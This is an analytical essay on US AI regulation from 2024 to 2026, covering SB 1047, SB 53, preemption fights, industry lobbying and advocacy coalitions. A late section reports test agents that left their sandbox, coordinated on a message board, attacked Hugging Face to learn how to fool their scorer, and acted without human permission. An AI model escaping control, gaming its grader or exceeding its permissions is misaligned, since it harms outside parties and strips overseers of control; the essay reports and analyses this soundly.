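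In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy, the voluntary plan it had offered California as a model. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dempsey's framework would not have prevented this, since it punished companies only for failing to publish or follow their plans, or for lying about them, and Anthropic had announced the change. In 2024 Wiener had given legislators a reason to expect such changes, telling them that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or "what kind of profit pressures" they would face.

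### Meta

The charge of hypocrisy fits Meta least. Its leaders had not called for licensing, and Yann LeCun, its chief scientist until late 2025, was one of the best-known critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

In June 2024, Meta vice president Rob Sherman sent Wiener a five-page letter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman said he shared the goal of safe development, but that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" because nobody had settled on benchmarks for the tests it required. Lofgren made a similar argument two months later. Sherman also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The issue affected Meta more than its main American rivals. People had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup, and Meta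 argued that developers would stop publishing models if the law held them responsible for what others did with them.

Wiener correctly replied that the bill did not ban open release, but Sherman had made the weaker and more plausible claim that it discouraged open release. Sherman's argument about testing was hard to reconcile with Meta's promise to the White House to test its models. Lofgren did not have this problem because she had made no such promise.

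Meta was the only one of the five companies that refused to sign the EU Code in 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. This pattern is consistent with a company that opposes binding rules on principle, and with one whose business depends on giving models away. The two motives are hard to separate because either would lead Meta to take the same position.

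### Money for elections and lobbying

Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. From 2025 the industry also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors national rules over varied state ones, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees that year to support industry-friendly state candidates.

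In February 2026, the month it dropped its pledge, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not establish OpenAI's policy. Still, by June 2026 the company said it supported the RAISE Act, while a committee its president had helped to fund had campaigned against the law's sponsor. A legislator could reasonably have been confused about what OpenAI wanted. The donations show that both sides cared a great deal about the outcome, but not why. Anthropic's $20 million could reflect belief in its warnings, an expectation that the resulting laws would help its business, or both.

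### The charge of regulatory capture

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator wrongly presented SB 1047 as a ploy by the leading AI companies to keep out competitors. Most of those companies objected to the bill. Transformer found that no large technology company had publicly supported it, and noted that both investors owned stakes in OpenAI, one of the supposed beneficiaries. With its $100 million threshold, the bill would also have done little to keep out start-ups, because very few could spend that much on a model.

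A subtler version of the theory is consistent with this evidence. A company could want regulation in general, because it reassures customers and deters newcomers, but oppose any particular bill that would cost it money. The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could have had both effects. If this version is right, such a company would support a rule whose terms suited it.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He blamed the company for the rush of state legislation, which he said was harming start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed a binding rule, so most companies' opposition to such rules doesn't answer him. Whether the accusation holds depends on whether the rules Anthropic supported would hurt its rivals more than itself.

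SB 53 places little burden on start-ups because its computing and revenue thresholds exclude most of them. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California to let an agency raise the threshold over time, and to exempt companies that retrain someone else's model if they spend less than a set minimum. A company trying to burden small competitors would have asked for rules that covered more of them.

Sacks has a better case if the rivals are other large companies. Amodei told Newsom that some developers had still not adopted safety plans and that others had been vague about theirs. A law requiring such plans costs less for a company that already has one, so it would have benefited Anthropic commercially by reducing a disadvantage the company had accepted voluntarily. The public would also benefit if the other developers improved.

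After OpenAI changed its position in September 2026, critics close to the White House said the companies wanted rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV. Lehane had asked for an exemption for start-ups and said safety rules should not become a way to restrict open models. An exemption removes the direct cost to start-ups, but larger companies might still have an advantage because customers may put more trust in companies that the law inspects, as France, Germany and Italy had worried in 2023.

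### Other explanations for the record

A real preference for federal law would explain some of the opposition to state bills. The best evidence for it would be a company that opposed a state rule but supported an equally strict federal one. OpenAI did not do this in 2024, and in 2025 Altman, speaking in Congress, opposed vetting before release. Since then the evidence has been mixed. OpenAI supports several state laws, which suggests it accepts some role for states, but it wants a federal framework to replace them later. Lehane wrote that the company expected to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but named no bill. If OpenAI backs a strong federal bill that leaves stricter state laws in place, its earlier objection to a patchwork of state laws will look less important than it claimed.

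Anthropic's record is consistent with an objection to particular clauses. Within a month, it proposed specific amendments and changed its position when legislators adopted them. Meta also objected to specific clauses, but it kept objecting after Wiener had amended the bill. Kwon's letter contains almost nothing a drafter could have used to revise the bill.

Competition explains why a company might break its own promise and still want a law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies can each delay a model for three months of extra testing. A company that delays alone loses $2 billion in sales to its rival, but if both delay, each loses $300 million. Each values its own testing at $1 billion for the disasters it might prevent. Neither will delay alone, because that would leave it $1 billion worse off, but a rule requiring both to delay would leave each $700 million better off. A company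 in this position should drop its unilateral pledges and support the law, and Anthropic did both.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to explain this way, since the bill would have covered its main American rivals too. Fear of Chinese competitors could explain some of it, but Kwon mentioned China only to argue for federal rules, which would not bind Chinese companies much better than California's would.

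If a company's warnings were insincere, we would expect it to give them when they posed no risk to its business and go quiet when they might hurt it. OpenAI's behaviour from 2023 to 2025 fits that pattern fairly well. It asked for licences when no bill existed, opposed the first serious bill, and stressed competition once the White House did. Its position in 2026 fits less well. It asked Congress for mandatory rules while Trump still resented anything that might slow the industry, which a company seeking only his favour had no reason to do. But by then it was also under public pressure over its agents' behaviour, and supporting rules may have been the easiest way to relieve that pressure.

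One of Lehane's proposals was a law requiring developers to give prompt written notice when a model gets past another organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys its systems or data. Reuters reported, in the story that The Business Times carried, that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring, and that company officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Lehane's rule would probably have required OpenAI to tell the site's owner. Critics can fairly say that the company could have done so without waiting for Congress, though supporters can cite its silence as a reason to make the rule mandatory.

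## Present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates: joint campaigns and splits, 2024 to 2026

On 19 September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, a group of organisations sent him a letter asking him to sign both that bill and AB 2013, which required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, posted the letter. In 2023, DAIR's researchers had asked for disclosure rules much like AB 2013's and had called fantasies of AI apocalypse a dangerous distraction. The organisations that wrote to Newsom gave neither bill priority. He vetoed SB 1047, and AB 2013 became law.

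### Who backed SB 1047

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill by proposing it or helping to write it, and then campaigning for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the political arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Encode Justice, the youth organisation, had joined Hickok and Rotenberg in 2023 in asking Schumer to consider people harmed by badly designed systems. Economic Security California Action campaigned on incomes and corporate power.

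The draft reflected the third sponsor's interests as well as the first's. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. It would also have required developers of covered models to publish uniform prices and barred them from anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or granting access. Both provisions address the concentration of power, one of DAIR's three complaints in 2023, rather than catastrophic risks such as pathogens.

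Even so, the coalition was narrow in June 2024. Most of the 39 organisations on the committee's list of supporters were AI safety groups, start-ups or investors. The exceptions included the large service workers' union SEIU California, the progressive network Indivisible and the Latino Community Foundation. Two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, said they would support the bill only if legislators amended it. DAIR and the AI Now Institute are on neither side's list, perhaps only because they did not lobby in Sacramento.

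Every registered opponent of SB 1047 was a business group. Lofgren, Ng and others had argued against the bill partly on behalf of people whom AI already harms, but no union, civil-rights group or consumer group registered against it. This suggests that such groups didn't see the bill as a threat to their own work, but it doesn't refute the argument, since they might have been busy with other bills.

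More supporters wrote to Newsom in September, after the bill had passed. They included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and more than 120 actors and producers, according to NOW's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. In the Hollywood letter, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2024), the signatories wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction" and that the bill's "billionaire opponents" still dismissed them as fantastical.

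The letter from ParentsTogether Action (2024) explains why a group with no position on rogue AI might want the bill. The group wrote that parents were "always playing catch up" with threats to their children, from social media to guns. Harm from social media is some evidence of how slowly legislators respond once a product is widely used, though not of whether a model can help to make a weapon. A person who has watched that happen may reasonably want rules earlier next time.

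### The ten-year ban

The two camps were closest in 2025, over a proposal that would have overridden laws that each supported. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities, for ten years, from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decision software, such as rules on deepfakes or algorithmic discrimination. Congress offered no federal rules to replace them. Laws that treated AI like any other technology would have survived, so a state could still have prosecuted an AI-assisted fraud under its ordinary fraud statute.

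The opponents wanted to protect different state laws. Child-safety groups relied on the states because Congress had repeatedly failed to pass an online safety law for children. Artists had a 2024 Tennessee law against copying a performer's voice without permission. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected to losing powers they were already using to protect consumers.

Many conservatives distrusted the large technology companies and did not want the federal government to overrule Republican states. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, called the groups he wanted to protect the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities.

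Groups worried about catastrophic risk had no state law to defend yet, but two bills were advancing. The California Senate approved SB 53 on 28 May, six days after the House vote, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June. Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that serious misuse might become possible in one to three years. On that forecast, a ten-year ban would have blocked state laws for the whole period in which they might help.

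These groups could campaign together without accepting one another's reasons. A singer who dismissed the risk of extinction and a researcher who thought deepfakes were a minor problem could call a senator with the same request.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz led the effort to pass the ban. Marsha Blackburn first agreed with him on a five-year version that exempted some laws protecting children and artists, provided they did not unduly burden AI. She withdrew her support when critics said the exemption was too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

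The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to drop the measure once he had lost, and other Republicans who liked the idea probably did the same. The idea soon returned, as Lennett (2026) describes in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. By March 2026 Blackburn was sponsoring a bill that combined preemption of state laws with protections for children, creators and conservative speech. This suggests that in 2025 she had objected to preemption that gave her constituents too little in return.

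### SB 53

Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action returned in 2025 to sponsor SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a group concerned with severe risks from advanced models, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

Wiener gave up most of SB 1047's restrictions. He dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement, and the duty on cloud companies to check who was renting enough computing power to train a covered model. SB 1047 tied fines to training cost, so under the June 2024 version the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train could have paid up to about $10 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost. SB 53's final amendments also barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, a small-scale preemption. Few cities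 were likely to regulate these models, so the sponsors lost little.

The coalition broadened as the bill was weakened. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than fifty supporters. They included the state's federation of labour unions, the ironworkers, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, alongside the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. Hickok and Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy joined, and Oakland Privacy moved from conditional to full support. The University of California, where the state hoped to house CalCompute, also backed the bill, although researchers from seven of its campuses had attacked SB 1047. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, and the Assembly's vote in September was 45 to 7, according to the Senate's floor analysis.

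Transparency suited both camps because they did not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe was. People who feared the models wanted developers to publish their safety plans, and people who thought the fear was advertising could want the same documents, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, that covers exaggerating the risk as well as concealing it, although statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. The sponsors also quoted the governor's expert panel, which had said that some risks had "unclear but growing evidence", and presented the bill as a way to learn more.

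The whistleblower rules appealed to unions because they stop employers from punishing workers who speak up, and to safety groups because much of what outsiders knew about the laboratories came from people like Saunders. Employees whose jobs involve assessing critical safety risks can take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that existing law already protected employees who report illegal acts or unsafe workplaces. But the expert panel had pointed out earlier that a company can break its own safety policy, and create a danger, without breaking any law.

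SB 53's whistleblower protections cover less than their supporters care about. They apply to reports of a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" or a breach of SB 53 itself, so an engineer who reports that a model discriminates against job applicants gains no new protection. The final amendments also removed protection for contractors, who include many of the people who test models for dangerous behaviour.

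The committee's staff wrote that deepfakes, bias and the displacement of workers were already having real effects, and contrasted them with "more speculative risks" such as loss of control. SB 53 addresses the second group. Campaigners on present harms got mostly indirect benefits from the bill, including three seats for labour and three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates on the 14-member body that would plan CalCompute if the legislature funded it. They gave up little by supporting the bill, because it overrode no state law they relied on.

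Trade associations had also changed their argument by then. The same three business groups complained that SB 53 failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", because its heavier duties covered only large companies. In 2024, NetChoice and its allies had called such harms entirely theoretical.

### What Congress offered in return for preemption

After the 99 to 1 vote, supporters of preemption began offering different concessions to different parts of the coalition. In March 2026 the White House proposed to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Its framework included protections for children, measures against scams and limits on unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, but opposed a new federal body to regulate AI. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that Republican leaders, having failed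 twice to attach preemption to unrelated legislation, hoped to add it to a package of children's online safety bills. Under such a deal, a parents' group could have won the federal law it wanted while groups worried about catastrophe lost SB 53.

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most capable models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government might be able to block an unsafe model's release, subject to a challenge in federal court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. A later Reuters report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the commerce secretary might demand proof of reasonable precautions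 and send government auditors to test products.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would provide at federal level |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that place "undue burdens" on AI; general laws protecting children and consumers survive | Protections for children, creators and victims of scams |
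| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing models, for three years | Published safety plans and audits every six months for the largest developers, also for three years |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Laws on certain model risks, such as help with weapons | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks; perhaps a power to block a release |
| Trahan's revised bill, November 2026 | Only state laws weaker than the federal one | Wider incident reporting; disclosure and audits when AI helps to build new AI |

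A Senate aide's examples of risks that states could no longer regulate under the September draft included a person using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, which is the kind of danger that SB 53 and the RAISE Act address. If the other examples were similar, advocates focused on catastrophic risk would mostly be giving up their own state laws in exchange for a stronger federal one, rather than gaining at everyone else's expense. Deepfake and discrimination laws would survive.

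The harm to other campaigners depended on how the drafters defined "certain risks", and they had published no text. If the federal law covered risks from "AI models" in general, it could override any state rule requiring developers to test a model for bias or for its effect on children. That would remove the remedy Hacker had recommended in Brussels, which was to fix a fault once at its source.

Preemption is also the main thing many companies want from Congress, so the first group to trade it away leaves the others less to bargain with. If the Senate gave companies a single national rule for every AI risk in exchange for a duty on weapons, groups campaigning on children or jobs would have little left to offer them. Overriding state laws one subject at a time does less damage, because each camp can then bargain over the laws on its own issue.

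The two camps also competed for legislative time. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Cruz, the committee chairman, cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying that he wanted to focus on child safety. Advocates who argued in 2023 that present harms should come first had assumed that legislative time was scarce, and Cruz gave the same reason for his choice. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the Senate talks had also stalled by the end of September.

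### Why the June draft failed to split them

Organisations from both camps objected to the House draft of June 2026, although it seemed well designed to divide them. The draft left regulation of AI use to the states, which protected most laws against present harms, and it offered safety groups binding duties and independent audits. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, opposing any preemption of state power over the "development and implementation" of AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said that tying state lawmakers' hands "would be a generational mistake". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers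 of advanced AI.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics of preemption, and two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. Representative Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

Narrow self-interest explains only part of this. The draft would have left in place most state laws that directly protect workers, so unions had less to lose than the safety groups did. But AB 2013, the training-data law the voice actors wanted, concerns how developers build models, and a court might well have found that the draft suspended it. Attorneys general had another reason to resist. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Trump's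 December order threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money over their AI laws, and that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. That made it harder to believe that preemption would be narrow and temporary, even though the draft's freeze on state laws would have expired with its safety rules.

Trahan's revision removes most of the reason for this quarrel. According to Politico's account, which Lau and colleagues summarise, it would override only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one. Suppose Congress gave developers five days to report a serious incident. California allows 15 days in most cases, and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it allows 72 hours. If federal law replaced both, reports would come faster in California but slower in New York. Under Trahan's rule, California's deadline would shorten to five days and New York's would stay at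 72 hours, so campaigners in each state could support it without asking the other to give anything up.

The rule is harder to apply when laws differ in kind. A court might have to decide whether a state law with strong whistleblower protection and no audits is weaker than a federal law with audits and no whistleblower protection. The rule would also benefit companies much less, since the strictest state could still set the standard for everyone, as Frazier had warned. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A bill that keeps the advocates together may therefore lose the Republican votes or the president's signature it needs.

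In these cases, the alliance was safest when a bill did not override anyone else's laws. The 2024 letter and SB 53 both met that condition. The 2025 campaign held together because the proposed ban on state AI laws threatened nearly everyone, and Blackburn left once someone could write a bill that gave her side what it wanted. The coalition outlasted the June draft because its members doubted that the bargain would stay within its stated limits. It has not faced a serious vote on a federal law that would give one camp what it wanted and clearly harm the other's interests.

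### What an endorsement is worth

The critics of 2023 would also object to these alliances, even those that required no sacrifice, because endorsements from unions, parents' groups and film stars make a forecast that experts dispute look like common knowledge. These groups are credible because they know about documented harms, and their support makes an undocumented danger seem credible too. The committee's analysis of SB 53 shows how this can happen. Staff discussed deepfakes in elections and chatbots posing as people on Reddit, then bioweapons and loss of control, under a single heading on the risks of frontier models. A busy legislator could conclude that the evidence for all four was similar, and then vote for a law that covers only the last two.

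The objection is right that endorsements are not evidence about risk. SEIU California knows a great deal about working conditions but has no special knowledge of virology, so its support should not raise anyone's estimate of the chance of an engineered pandemic. The same applies to the registered opponents of SB 1047, which included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. Legislators can use these lists to see who will be pleased or angry, but it is a mistake to treat the names as evidence about risk, and a broad coalition makes that mistake easier.

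How much this matters depends on what the law does. If the danger turns out to be small, the unions that backed SB 53 will have supported some unnecessary paperwork. By contrast, an official using the power to block releases, which senators discussed in September 2026, would have to judge how dangerous a particular model is. A company could challenge that judgement in court, where the number of organisations that supported the law would not help the government prove that the model was dangerous.

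## Rogue agents, the "hoax" charge and the stalled bills, July to December 2026

On 19 July 2026 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to some of the company's own AI agents, which had spent ten days breaking into computers inside and outside the company. Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion three days earlier. OpenAI connected its agents to that intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Until then, people who called loss of control hypothetical could also point to the lack of a serious example.

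### How the agents got out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the incident. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. In the test, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, to see what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release.

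The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents seldom gave up on them. Stuck agents began leaving one another messages in an internal software store and found a way through it to the internet.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had a way to work out the hidden answers without doing the tasks. But a published paper about the test led them to expect that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. Their most common reason for joining the attack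 was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents took some private data from Hugging Face but gained nothing in the test.

Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another stopped because its task did not include attacking a real company. It resumed when a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, though no person had given permission.

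### Which earlier claims the intrusion tests

The intrusion does the most damage to the claim that loss of control is fiction. SB 53's list of dangers includes a model that evades its developer's control, and these agents did so for more than a week before OpenAI understood what was happening. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". But the company regained control, stopped the tests and quarantined the model's weights. The agents were pursuing a test score, and investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The intrusion is therefore strong evidence that a model can escape its developer's controls for a time, but only weak evidence that one would try to seize power or could keep it.

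It also contradicts the idea that harm needs a malicious user. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people had asked them to hack something, with the usual safeguards reduced. A supporter of use-based regulation can therefore argue that running the test was the dangerous use.

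The intrusion, like the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, does not refute the trade groups that called the harms SB 1047 addressed "entirely theoretical", because nobody was hurt. It also provides no evidence about biological weapons, and a single case is very little evidence of how often such incidents will happen or how bad they will get.

It also does not show that the products people buy would behave this way. OpenAI reran the test with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, and reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring, which did not cover the July tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so this claim is a poor guide to how they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

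The episode could still be treated as one company's negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs, and the company admits that an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported OpenAI's conclusion that alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its makers' intentions, had failed as much as security had. Both explanations are probably true. If carelessness was the main cause, lawmakers could reasonably prefer ordinary liability to a new regime for frontier models. A fault in how the models learn, however, would concern every developer.

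METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They were unpaid and had about 1,300 agent transcripts. But OpenAI limited them to 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported, and the agreed scope left out the safeguards and the company's response. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, stressing that this was her personal view.

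### The warnings of September

Jacob Coxon quit on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that improve themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* quotes him as saying that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". His widely quoted remarks did not explain how this would happen or put a figure on the risk. Like Toner's and Saunders's remarks two years earlier, they were good evidence of what people in the laboratories believe.

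Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, quotes a policy adviser who thought most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. But Saunders had told a Senate subcommittee much the same thing in 2024, and the senators had moved on to other questions. Congress's response had changed more than the message, most likely because of the July intrusion. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

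Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build the next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the July intrusion, because he thought agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

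Amodei's forecast gives a mechanism and a date, between March and September 2027, as his Senate forecast about biology did in 2023, but this one gives no probability. It also assumes that the next agents will behave as badly as those of July and be as loosely guarded, though companies say they are fixing both problems. Amodei thought it was a mistake to dismiss the intrusion as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

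His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. In his view, the 2023 call for a pause had "made little sense" because models of that time could barely act in the world and there was little to learn from studying them.

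Altman said that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not have helped in July, because OpenAI never meant to release the model responsible.

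### Denial, suspicion and caution

On 14 September Trump replied in a series of posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reproduces the one in which he called AI taking over the world a hoax, along with "all other things bad", which would also cover the pathogen and the power grid. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Speaking to a technology conference by telephone the same day, he again called the whole thing a hoax, then added that "we have to be a little bit careful". He thus denied the risk of a takeover and left the other risks to the president's judgement, a safeguard that lasts only as long as his term.

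Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would ruin them. Amodei's request has an ordinary commercial explanation, because he wanted limits on every leading company and wrote that developers would not lose their "commercial advantage" in a coordinated slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier, and mentioned a reading of Amodei's essay as marketing before a share sale. Both companies had filed in June to go public, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. A commercial motive would not make Amodei's warning false.

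Amodei had paired his proposed slowdown with tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, attacked the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cared more about who was giving the warnings. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Sacks and Ted Cruz shared posts asking whether Coxon was working with non-profits that give to liberal causes. The *Wall Street Journal* found that some of these groups had ties to Anthropic staff, and Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Even a coordinated campaign can publicise something real, and the evidence about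 July came from the company the story embarrassed, the company its agents attacked and investigators who took no fee.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the risks overblown, and he took Trump's call on stage. Judging people by their motives would count against him as well, because a slower expansion of AI could cut demand for chips and data centres. Shares slipped that Monday morning for the same reason.

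House Speaker Mike Johnson said that talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated, but he argued mainly against regulating in haste. On 13 September he told CNN that if Congress tried to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Two days later, in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said of AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should", but ruled out a moratorium.

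Johnson's point about panic is fair. The House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign, which was little time to write a law on a subject most of them had only begun to study. His objection to a moratorium is a good answer to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted one, but Amodei had not asked for one. In advising the companies, Johnson also overlooked why they wanted the government's help. Altman had told his staff he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

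The argument that a reporting law would put the US lead over China at risk looked weaker by November. Lau and colleagues report that a Republican committee chairman released licensing records showing that Trump's Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. A government worried enough about its lead to oppose a reporting law would be unlikely to approve those sales.

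Not all Republicans followed Trump. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that others thought the warnings were a money grab. The table shows what some leading figures said about the danger and, separately, about a law.

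| | On the danger | On a federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Takeover is a "hoax", though some care is needed | Unnecessary, because the government has enough power already |
| Johnson | Talk of extinction is overstated | Not in haste; the companies can police themselves |
| Senator Thom Tillis | Rejects the word "hoax" | Industry should write its own rules first, and Congress could then make some of them law |
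| Cruz | "This is scary stuff" | Wants a bill that both parties support |
| Hawley | The July intrusion was the failure of a faulty product | Wants developers to be liable and the government to test models |
| Sanders | Many experts say that nobody can control the technology | Wants a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |

In September, Tillis and Johnson both wanted Congress to wait, but only Johnson thought the fears were overstated. More evidence about rogue agents might have persuaded Johnson. To persuade Tillis, who retires this winter, a proponent would have had to argue about whether industry can write its own rules.

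### Who changed position

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz | May 2025: complains that Biden's order cast AI as "dangerous and opaque" | 9 September 2026: "This is scary stuff" |
| Altman | May 2025: a requirement to vet systems before release would be "disastrous" | September 2026: no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness" |
| Amodei | June 2024: the regulation in SB 1047 comes too early | September 2026: companies "must slow the pace" |
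| Trump | Before September 2026: favours kill switches | 14 September 2026: the president is the only guardrail AI needs |

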